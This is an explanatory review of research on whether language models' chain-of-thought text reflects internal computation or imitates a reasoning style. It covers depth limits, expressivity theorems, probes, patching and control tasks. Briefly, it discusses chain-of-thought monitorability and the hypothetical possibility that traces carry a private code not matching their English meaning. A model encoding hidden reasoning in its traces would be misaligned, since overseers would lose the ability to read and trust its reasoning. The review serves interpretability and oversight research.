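# Internal states or surface templates: how language models produce chain-of-thought reasoning

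## What happens inside a model as it writes out its reasoning?

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. One such text is called a reasoning trace. Researchers first obtained traces by prompting models with a few worked examples or asking them to think step by step. Models prompted this way solved more arithmetic and logic problems than when they answered at once. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then fine-tuned models on annotated traces and later used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and so reinforced whatever chains of thought led to them. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, either through this kind of reinforcement learning or on traces from other models.

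The reward usually depends only on the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to the model's internal activity, because training shapes both mainly through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. This training doesn't require the trace to describe how the model reached its answer, although it reads like such a description. Whether it is one depends on what the network computes between one word and the next. In nearly all current models, that network is a transformer.

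### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in its input, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the stream after any layer is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called the activation, or hidden state.

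A layer has two main parts, a feedforward network and attention. The feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights for the current position and all earlier ones, but not later ones, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's vector.

After the top layer, the model converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass, so a trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 forward passes through the same weights.

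### Two channels from one step to the next

In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguish two routes by which one pass can influence the next. One is the sampled token, which returns to the bottom of the stack as a new embedding and must go through every layer. This route carries little information. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a token conveys about 15 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of about 33,000, whereas a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 40,960 bits.

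The other route is the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention needs from every layer at every earlier token. A new token can therefore draw on far more than the words already written. But attention in a given layer can use only what had reached that same layer at earlier positions. At later tokens, layers 21 and above can use a state that layer 20 produced, but layers 1 to 20 cannot. Wang and colleagues call such states "depth-frozen". The output of the top layer never enters the cache.

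If a model with 40 layers computes a partial result at layer 15 for one token, the computation for a later token can use that result from layer 16 onward. If this produces the next result at layer 28, a third token's computation can use it from layer 29, leaving twelve layers for all the remaining steps, however many more tokens the model processes. Each step that relies only on activations must happen at a higher layer than the one before, so a chain of such steps can't extend past layer 40. Only a sampled token can carry a result back to the first layer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, must at some point pass through the text.

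*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes the tokens as the sole carrier of information between passes. It compares the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. The paper argues that this description holds despite the cache, which contains nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. An unwritten result can sit in the cache and serve a later token, provided the model could work it out again from the existing text in one pass through its layers. The model therefore cannot accumulate unwritten results indefinitely.

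*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do between interpretable points, which in an ordinary transformer are the tokens. It counts the elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, on the longest path from one point to the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it calculates upper bounds of 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. Most of these operations are nested sums inside matrix multiplications, so the figures can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps and are more useful for comparing models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to open-weight models that write chains of thought. It finds none above 17,000, with slow growth over recent years. Developers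 have increased serial computation mostly by letting models write more.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved that a transformer whose chain of thought is replaced with filler can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth, which on the most strongly serial tasks does no better than chance. They tested this with the task of multiplying a sequence of elements from a 60-element group in which the order of the factors matters. Small transformers that they trained to write the running product solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Erasing the chain also lowered the scores of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME. This shows that these models depended on their chains, but not that every model must,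 because nobody knows how well a model of fixed depth could do on those problems in principle.

The depth argument applies only to long computations, since a short one can finish inside a single pass without appearing in the text. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a reader can understand the reasoning that does appear. Korbak and colleagues expect that readers mostly can, because models learn first from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do, but they consider this a habit that further training could erode.

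Some newer designs loosen the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues feeds the top-layer state of one step into the bottom of the next along with the token, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives each layer access to the outputs of higher layers at the previous position. In both, higher layers can pass information to lower ones without first converting it into a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it does, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought so too but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra,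 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Where a partial result could sit

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) uses small arithmetic puzzles that make the possibilities easy to list. One is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?". After three worked examples in the prompt, the model restates the equations and then writes "C = 3", "B = 2 + 3", "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". It has to compute three values, with B depending on C and A depending on B.

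The equation for C comes last in the question, and attention only reaches backwards, so no position before the end of that equation can hold C's value, 3, or the values of B and A, which depend on it. After that, the model could compute these values in several ways. For example, the middle layers at the final digit of "C = 1 + 2" could add the two numbers and leave 3 in the residual stream. At the question mark that follows, a higher layer could read this value and add 2 to get 5, and a still higher layer could add 1 to get 6. In that case the model would have its answer before it started writing, and the trace would only write out what it had already computed.

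Alternatively, the model might compute none of the values until it has written "C =" in the trace. The layers at that equals sign then compute 3, the model writes it, and the digit becomes input to the first layer, so all the layers are available for adding 2. In this case the text stores the intermediate results, and each sum exists in the activations only shortly before the model writes it. A model might also combine the two approaches, working out C while it processes the question and leaving B and A for later.

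The depth limit does not determine which arrangement a model uses, because three one-digit additions might well fit into the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Kudo and colleagues examined. The question needs experiments, and these are difficult because inputs leave copies of themselves at later positions. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, changed one digit in the middle of a word problem and could still detect which digit it was from the activations at the last token of the prompt, in all four models tested. If the 1 and the 2 of "C = 1 + 2" both leave such copies at a later position, then a classifier that recovers 3 from that position may be doing the addition itself. An internal state is therefore information in the activations that represents an intermediate result or a stage of the task and that later computation uses, not just any value that a classifier can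 recover.

### One trace, two readings

The ambiguity is greater with words than with digits. Suppose a model working on the same puzzle writes, "C = 3, so B = 2 + 3 = 6. Wait, let me check. 2 + 3 = 5, so B = 5 and A = 6."

On one reading, the second sentence describes a change inside the model. After writing the wrong digit, the model attended again to the 2 and the 3, its layers computed 5, and the conflict between that 5 and the 6 it had written made "Wait" a likely next token. If this is right, the activations before "Wait" should depend on whether the sum was wrong, and the model should write the word much less often after correct sums.

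On the other reading, the model learned to write "Wait, let me check" after a result because the phrase often appeared there in its training traces. "Wait", like "But" or "Therefore", is a discourse marker, a word that signals a turn in the text. A recurring pattern of such words, or of step markers and layout, is a surface template if a model can reproduce it without performing the inference it suggests. The correction that follows is consistent with this reading. After "let me check", the most likely continuation is to redo the sum, and a second attempt at 2 + 3 will usually give 5 whether or not any internal state had represented the error.

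The readings also overlap, because the model takes each token it writes as input. A "Wait" that reflected nothing about the model's internal state when it was written may still change what the model computes next. Levy and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to its English meaning. They illustrate this with a procedure that computes a number sequence correctly but writes each term ten too high, then subtracts ten whenever it reads a term back. They argue only that this could happen, and offer no evidence that any model uses the sentence this way.

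### Tools for looking inside

The same words fit both readings, so researchers examine or alter the model's activations. To examine them, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen variable, such as the value of C, from the activations at a given place. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of layer, position and variable, using 10,000 puzzles for training and 2,000 for testing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) placed its probes at the equals sign of each sum in a written trace.

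A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each direction, called an SAE feature, will stand for one concept. *CircuitSteer* (2026) notes that a single dimension of the residual stream often mixes several concepts.

Probes and features describe what is present in a model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents activation patching as a common method. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into the same place in another run and checks whether the output changes. If an activation from a puzzle in which C is 4 makes the model write 4 in a puzzle in which C is 3, the model was using something stored at that place.

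Steering adds a chosen direction v to a model's activations while it generates text, so that a hidden state h becomes h + λv, where λ sets the strength. A researcher might add a direction associated with checking and count how often the model rechecks a sum and how often the recheck is right.

Few researchers doubt that writing out intermediate steps can improve answers. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) frames the dispute as being over what the improvement is evidence of. Wang argues that researchers should by default treat the activations as the place where reasoning happens and the text as a partial view of it, but concedes that most experiments change the text, the activations and the amount of computation all at once. Alternatively, the model may use the text to store results it needs next, as the depth limit requires for long enough problems. A third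 possibility is that much of the text reproduces the form of reasoning texts seen in training, while the inference it suggests happens elsewhere or not at all.

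## What are the rival accounts, and what does each predict?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* is a position paper with supporting experiments. Wang distinguishes three things that usually change together when a model writes a chain of thought. S is the meaning of the visible text. Z is the latent-state trajectory, the sequence of hidden states that carries the model's intermediate commitments, such as a partial sum or a provisional answer. B is serial compute, the budget for any further computation, search or sampling.

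Wang proposes three hypotheses. According to H1, multi-step reasoning happens mainly in the hidden states (Z), and the text is a partial interface that sometimes reflects the model's internal commitments and sometimes disrupts them. According to H2, the text itself carries the reasoning, and the hidden states matter because they produce the text. According to H0, the null hypothesis, most of the gains come from the budget (B), and it makes little difference whether the model uses it for words or hidden states. A fourth account, which Wang does not test, treats chain of thought as imitation.

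Wang favours H1 and cites three kinds of earlier evidence for it. Written chains often omit or misstate what led to the answer, probes can sometimes predict whether an answer will be right before the text reaches it, and changing selected activations can improve reasoning without a written chain. Wang gives most weight to interventions that hold the amount of computation fixed and treats probe results alone as suggestive. By that standard, much of the support is moderate at best, because several of the intervention studies did not hold computation fixed.

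The depth limit also restricts H1, because in an ordinary transformer Z depends on the text once a problem is long enough. H1 is easiest to defend when the layers can do the unwritten part of the work.

### Text as a store and text as style

The word "surface" blurs two ways the text could matter. The text can store results that later computation reads, such as the 5 in "B = 5", and it can have the style of a reasoned argument, including its connectives, layout and tone. In the equation puzzle, the string "3, 5, 6" would store every result with almost none of that style, while "Let me think about this carefully" has the style but no results. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave reasoning models fragments of traces and found that they could still use the important information in them, even when the text was so degraded that it had high perplexity, meaning that a language model would assign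 it a very low probability. Such text reads little like a reasoned argument, so the benefit presumably came from the information it stored.

Levy and colleagues defend the store without defending the prose. They separate "reasoning tokens", the symbols that the model reads back, from "reasoning text", which is what an English reader takes the same symbols to mean. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is a sum of products of earlier terms:

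C₀ = 1, and Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀.

The program reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and writes 42. It needs all five numbers, but few people would say the list explains how it got 42, because the list contains none of the multiplications or additions. Another program could compute two terms at a time and write only the second, so a reader can't tell from the list how many terms a program computed.

This is an unusual kind of H2 because the computation needs the text, but the model may not use the text's ordinary English meaning. Like Korbak and colleagues, Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may keep the meaning the model uses close to the ordinary one, and they add that a private code might require extra computation. They offer this only as a hypothesis.

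### What the theorems show

The strongest support for the store account comes from theorems about what transformers can compute. These theorems classify problems by the circuits that can solve them as the input length n grows. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows as log n can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. If it can first write a chain whose length is polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

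Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that shorter chains add less to what a transformer can compute. Chains of length log n, where n is the length of the input, add little, if anything. Chains about as long as the input allow a transformer to recognise every regular language. This means it can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, such as keeping the running product of a sequence of elements from a finite group.

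Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can compute any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. Their construction numbers the gates and puts each one's type and inputs into the position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. At each step, attention fetches the gate's input values from the text, the feedforward network computes its output, and the model writes that bit. Suppose gate 3 is NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is AND of input 2 and gate 3. If input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3, then reads that 1 and input 2 and writes 1 for gate 4. Because each written bit re-enters at the first layer, the circuit can be far deeper than the network.

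A related proof uses the tokens as the log of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The tape is not in the model's input, so the model has to work out the current symbol from the log. It adds up the past movements to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

Li and colleagues also checked whether chains help because models read them or only because they provide more information in training. They trained some small transformers to predict each partial result from the question and the earlier results, and others to predict the same partial results from the question alone. On composing permutations of five objects, only the models that could read earlier results did well. Accuracy without a chain mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing. On addition modulo 7, which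 is in TC⁰, shallow models could do well at moderate lengths without reading earlier results.

These theorems show what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. Some also assume an idealised form of attention. The separation between TC⁰ and P was still a conjecture as of August 2026. For constant-precision transformers, however, the gain is certain, because without a chain they can't determine whether an arbitrarily long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The tokens in all these constructions are bits or machine states, so the proofs support the view that text serves as a store but have no bearing on the role of its style.

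### Would any serial computation do?

Li and colleagues present their theorem as support for the idea that chains of thought help by allowing more serial computation, and Wang cites it in support of H0. But the theorem's construction stores each result in a token, so it fits H2 equally well. Distinguishing H0 from H2 would require a case where the model does serial computation without producing informative text.

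Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can't provide this serial computation, because no dot depends on the output of an earlier pass and the model can process them all in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens solves exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the effect as "wider" computation, whereas a chain of thought allows deeper computation. So if filler fails on a serial task, the failure doesn't refute H0, which is about serial computation.

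Repeating a transformer's layers can provide serial computation without written reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with padding that repeats a block of layers on the order of (log n)ᵈ times can solve exactly the problems that similar circuits of depth (log n)ᵈ can solve. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer with T loops can simulate T steps of chain of thought. In principle, then, a model doesn't need the text if its architecture has another way of feeding results back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the amount of unwritten serial computation in a recurrent network can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, but in an ordinary transformer it can grow only with the logarithm of that number.

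Wang's main objection to H0 is that it can explain why more budget helps, but not why particular internal states matter or why changing a few specific activations can improve reasoning. Wang also warns that if every improvement counts as an effect of more budget, no result can contradict H0.

### Constrained imitation

In *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, Shao and Cheng (2025) argue that an instruction to think step by step acts as a structural constraint, making the model favour sequences that resemble the worked solutions in its training data. Accuracy rises, on their account, because such sequences often end in correct answers. In their notation, the answer A comes from the distribution P(A | Q, instruction, s₁, …, sₖ), where Q is the question and each step sᵢ becomes part of the context for the next.

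They contrast this with "true reasoning", which requires combining known concepts in new ways, manipulating abstract symbols whatever their surface form, understanding causes, detecting inconsistencies and generalising to problems with a new structure. They expect models that use chain of thought to do badly on structurally new problems, to be sensitive to phrasing and to make plausible-looking mistakes. They argue that a model might add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying steps it has seen, but would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar symbol system. They report no experiments and call their comparison of the two kinds of system hypothetical.

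Most of this definition concerns how widely an ability extends. A model could fall short of it and still compute and use intermediate results on familiar problems. In the carrying example, to continue "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry" correctly, the model must produce a 1 and then add it to the two digits in the next column. Stock phrases do not supply the right digits for sums that were absent from the training data. If the model reliably gets such sums right, it must be using the carry, either by reading it from the text or by keeping it in the activations.

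The imitation and internal-state accounts are compatible because the training objective rewards imitation, and a network can imitate a reasoning step by computing its intermediate result. The accounts conflict only over the stronger claim that the network reproduces the form of a step without computing its content. That claim might be true of some sentences in a trace, such as "Wait, let me check", and false of others.

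### Five tests

A researcher can reword a trace while keeping its results, replace it with filler, change one of its intermediate results, alter the activations directly, or check how early a probe can predict the answer. Wang derives some predictions for these tests, mainly about activations and early answers. Shao and Cheng predict sensitivity to phrasing. The remaining entries are inferences from the accounts.

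| Test | Latent trajectory (H1) | Text as store (a form of H2) | Serial compute (H0) | Constrained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Little effect if the new wording leads to the same states | Little effect if the results survive, unless the model uses a private code | Little effect at equal length | Accuracy falls if the wording becomes unfamiliar |
| Meaningless filler | Benefit can survive if the hidden work fits into the layers | Benefit disappears when later steps need stored results | Benefit survives if the filler adds the computation the task needs | Benefit disappears with the familiar form |
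| Edited steps | Answer often stays the same | Answer changes in line with the edit | Little effect at equal length | Later text follows the edit if it fits a familiar pattern |
| Edited activations | Answer changes even if the visible text does not | Main effect comes through what the model writes or reads back | No more effect than a comparable random edit | No clear prediction |
| Early decodability | Answer often readable before the text states it | Answer not readable before the steps it depends on | No specific prediction | Possible if the problem resembles a familiar one |

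A single result can fit more than one account. If a model's answer stays the same after a step is edited, the model may have reached that answer earlier, as H1 predicts, or it may have used the question again to correct the error. If a probe can predict the answer from the question alone, the model may have recognized a familiar problem type without any intermediate steps. Researchers can distinguish the accounts more clearly by altering the text and the activations separately on the same problems.

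### Wang's test programme

Wang proposes a design with six conditions: a baseline, a change to the meaning of the text, a control text of equal length without the relevant content, an intervention on the activations, a sham intervention that uses the same amount of compute, and extra compute alone. Researchers must decide in advance which pattern of results would support which hypothesis.

Wang then ran a larger set of experiments on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared surface methods such as free-form chains and structured scratchpads, latent methods such as steering, and compute methods such as majority voting and tree search. Wang used validation data to select the best method of each type for a given amount of computation, measured as a weighted count of decoding steps, cache steps, activation edits, verifier and tool calls, and search branches.

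The tasks came in four regimes. "Ordinary" tasks required no written trace. In "constitutive" tasks, success depended on one, such as visible carries in an addition. "Search-dominant" tasks relied on generating and checking many candidates, and mixed tasks combined these demands. Wang generated arithmetic, graph, planning and code problems for each regime, and assigned each one a public benchmark.

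| Regime | Winning family | Lead on generated tasks, in points | Benchmark | Lead on benchmark, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Latent | 2.4 | GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics) | 1.9 |
| Constitutive | Surface | 2.1 | HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 2.3 |
| Search-dominant | Compute | 3.2 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 3.4 |
| Mixed | None | 0.5 | HumanEval+ (programming) | 0.6 |

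In each regime except the mixed one, the winning family of methods was the same on all three models. But the design of the tasks largely determines which family wins. Methods that write a trace have an advantage when success depends on the trace, and in the "ordinary" version of the arithmetic problems the carries exist only as latent states. GSM8K-Platinum and MATH-500 are both sets of mathematics problems, and MATH-500 counts as search-dominant partly because Wang's set-up gives it search and a verifier. Latent methods won one regime in four, which supports treating latent reasoning as the default only if that regime is the ordinary one, as Wang assumes.

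The winning methods use only 1.25 to 2.25 times the budget of a direct answer, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. The programme therefore hardly tests long traces, where the depth argument gives the text its strongest role. The leads are also small, and Wang reports no random seeds, error bars or sizes for the data splits. A score of 57% on 500 problems, roughly what Qwen3-8B achieved on MATH-500, already has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

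Wang's causal tests are more informative than the leads. Wang looked for a mediator, an internal state through which the model reaches its answer. On GSM8K-Platinum, an early readout of this state had an AUC of 0.70, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Removing the state lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham removal. Copying it from a correct run into an incorrect one rescued 6.3 points more than a random patch. Corrupting the text while preserving the state lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, and corrupting the state while preserving the text lowered it by 4.9 points more. On HotpotQA the contrast reversed, and corrupting the written plan lowered accuracy by 1.9 points more than removing the state.

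If these numbers hold up, the models used some internal state on short mathematics problems and did not merely carry a readable trace of it. The comparison with the text is harder to interpret. Text can affect a later answer only through the activations it produces, so removing the right activations should reduce performance under H2 as well. On HotpotQA, removing activations reduced performance by 5.0 points. There is also no common scale for comparing how severe it is to corrupt a sentence and to remove a state.

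The programme gives researchers a reason to examine activations on short problems, but it does not establish a default assumption that reasoning models in general reason in their internal states. Wang accepts that evidence could overturn this default. It would weaken if matched experiments repeatedly showed that editing the text had more effect than editing the activations, or that extra compute alone recovered the gains. The stronger text effects are most likely to appear on long serial problems.

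## How can an internal state be told from a pattern of style?

Suppose a probe on the activations just before the word "Wait" usually predicts whether the preceding sum was wrong. The error in "B = 2 + 3 = 6" can be worked out from the text alone, so the probe may only be detecting it from digits copied into the activations. Or the activations may represent the error without affecting whether the model writes "Wait".

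*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports mixed results from experiments on whether models use the information that probes detect. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. This improved the model's subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it used the information the probe had detected. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property that probes predicted well did not always reduce the model's performance much. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

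### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that used activations from ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For comparison, they built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

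| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because the identity of the word is easier to access there.

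*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but two earlier papers criticise them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same random label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. It questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that could help a probe predict random labels.

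Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Reasoning traces raise the same difficulty, because whether a sum is wrong depends on several tokens together. A researcher can shuffle the labels among traces instead, but this doesn't always give a clean baseline. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded in 33% to 42% of groups, where chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find out why. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, well above chance but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

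Even a highly selective probe may be reading something that is plain from the text. Ruling this out takes other tests.

### Tests for an internal state

In the table, a "measure" is anything a researcher computes from activations, such as a probe's score or the strength of an SAE feature.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Trains a classifier on the words alone, with the same labels and data split | The activations gave the probe information that this classifier could not get from the words | The words are enough to explain the score |
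| Matched wording | Compares passages that have the same words but involve different inferences | The measure responds to more than the local words | The measure follows the words |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a passage but keeps its inference | The measure does not depend on particular phrases | The measure depends on vocabulary or style |
| Cue-word insertion | Adds words such as "Wait" or "Therefore" to text without reasoning | The words alone do not trigger the measure | The words alone trigger it |
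| Position, length and difficulty controls | Compares cases that are alike in these respects, or adds them to the baseline | The measure predicts something beyond them | One of them may explain the score |
| Causal use | Patches or removes activations and compares the effect with a sham change | Later output depends on what the researcher changed | The information may be unused, or the model may have another copy |
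| Matched computation | Gives each condition the same number of tokens, passes and samples | Extra computation does not explain the difference | Extra computation may explain it |

A probe can easily beat a text-only baseline that counts words, but beating a fine-tuned language model is much harder. A perfect classifier that knew the model's weights could always match the probe, because the weights and the tokens so far completely determine the activations. If a strong text-only classifier does match the probe, the model may still have computed the same thing internally, but the probe's score is not evidence that it did.

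A test that matches wording has to vary the earlier text or the model's weights, because the same model given identical text from the first token will have identical activations. For instance, the sentence "C = 3, so B = 6" is correct if the question says "B = 3 + C" and wrong if it says "B = 2 + C". A probe for errors should separate the two cases at the final digit, but one that has learned only the usual wording of mistakes will give them similar scores. Paraphrasing and inserting cue words test for the same fault by varying the wording but not the reasoning. These tests are particularly important for SAE features that supposedly detect reasoning.

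Researchers need to control for position and length because wrong answers often come from longer traces, and a trajectory can drift further over a longer trace. They need to control for difficulty because a probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard, without detecting the errors themselves. They also need to keep all traces of one question together, in either the training data or the test data. Kirin reports that splitting related examples at random had inflated the results of an earlier paper. However, these controls can also remove part of a real effect. For example, if an internal representation of an error causes the model to write more, comparing only traces of equal length will hide that.

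Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a causal test to label the data for their probe. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the activation at each token of the chain into the last position of the direct prompt, at the same layer, and labelled it "recovering" if the model now answered correctly. On average, 17% of activations from Llama's chains and 28% from Qwen's were recovering. A linear probe distinguished these from the others on unseen questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

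Unlike labels taken from the wording, these labels record what an activation can do. But they show only that the direct run could use the activation, not that the original chain did. The main results also come from near the top of the network, where an activation could pass the test because it is about to produce the answer as the next word, without representing any reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, an activation that favours "yes" for an unrelated reason would pass half the time.

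Matching computation is easy to get wrong with reasoning models because they may keep reasoning when told not to. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues instructed two versions of Qwen3-4B to answer without a chain of thought. The ordinary version wrote about 24 reasoning tokens on average, and the reasoning version wrote about 575. Comparing the reasoning model with and without this instruction therefore does not compare reasoning with answering immediately.

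### An invented example

Suppose a researcher gives a model twenty questions and samples ten traces for each. Ten of the questions are hard, and the model gets each one wrong in eight traces and right in two. The other ten are easy, and the counts are reversed. This gives 100 wrong traces and 100 right ones, which can form 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right trace. A probe on the activations gives the wrong trace the higher error score in 8,800 of these pairs, so its AUROC is 0.88.

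A classifier given only whether each question is hard or easy, not the trace, would rank 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs correctly, because in those pairs the wrong trace comes from a hard question and the right one from an easy question. Another 3,200 pairs are ties because both questions are equally hard, and each tie counts as half. The classifier would rank the remaining 400 pairs incorrectly. Its AUROC would be (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, so most of the probe's apparent success could come from question difficulty.

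To remove difficulty, the researcher compares only traces of the same question. Each question gives 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs, or 320 in all, and the probe ranks 224 of them correctly:

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Ranked correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 8,800 | 0.88 |
| Same question | 320 | 224 | 0.70 |
| Same question and similar length | 150 | 93 | 0.62 |
| Same question, similar length and same use of "Wait" | 60 | 32 | 0.53 |

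In the last row, "Wait" appears in both traces or in neither. With 60 pairs, the standard error is at least 0.06, so the researcher can't distinguish 0.53 from guessing. The researcher also can't rule out a modest signal, because the controls removed more than 99% of the pairs. A better experiment would generate many more traces per question, or edit the traces so that wording and correctness vary independently.

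### A looped model under the same tests

Kirin applied a similar sequence of tests to a real probe, which had to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It answered questions from a synthetic set called Horizon Logic. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

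In earlier versions of the work, the probe received everything up to the line containing the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the responses to one set of questions stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore generated new responses and gave the probe only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding any response that had stated its conclusion by then. Every passage was the same length, so length could not explain the result.

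The first baseline was token confidence, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It did barely better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.758. Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new questions that needed longer proofs and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the depth of the proof, the length of the prompt and the correct option.

| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC with activations | Increase (95% interval) |
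|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

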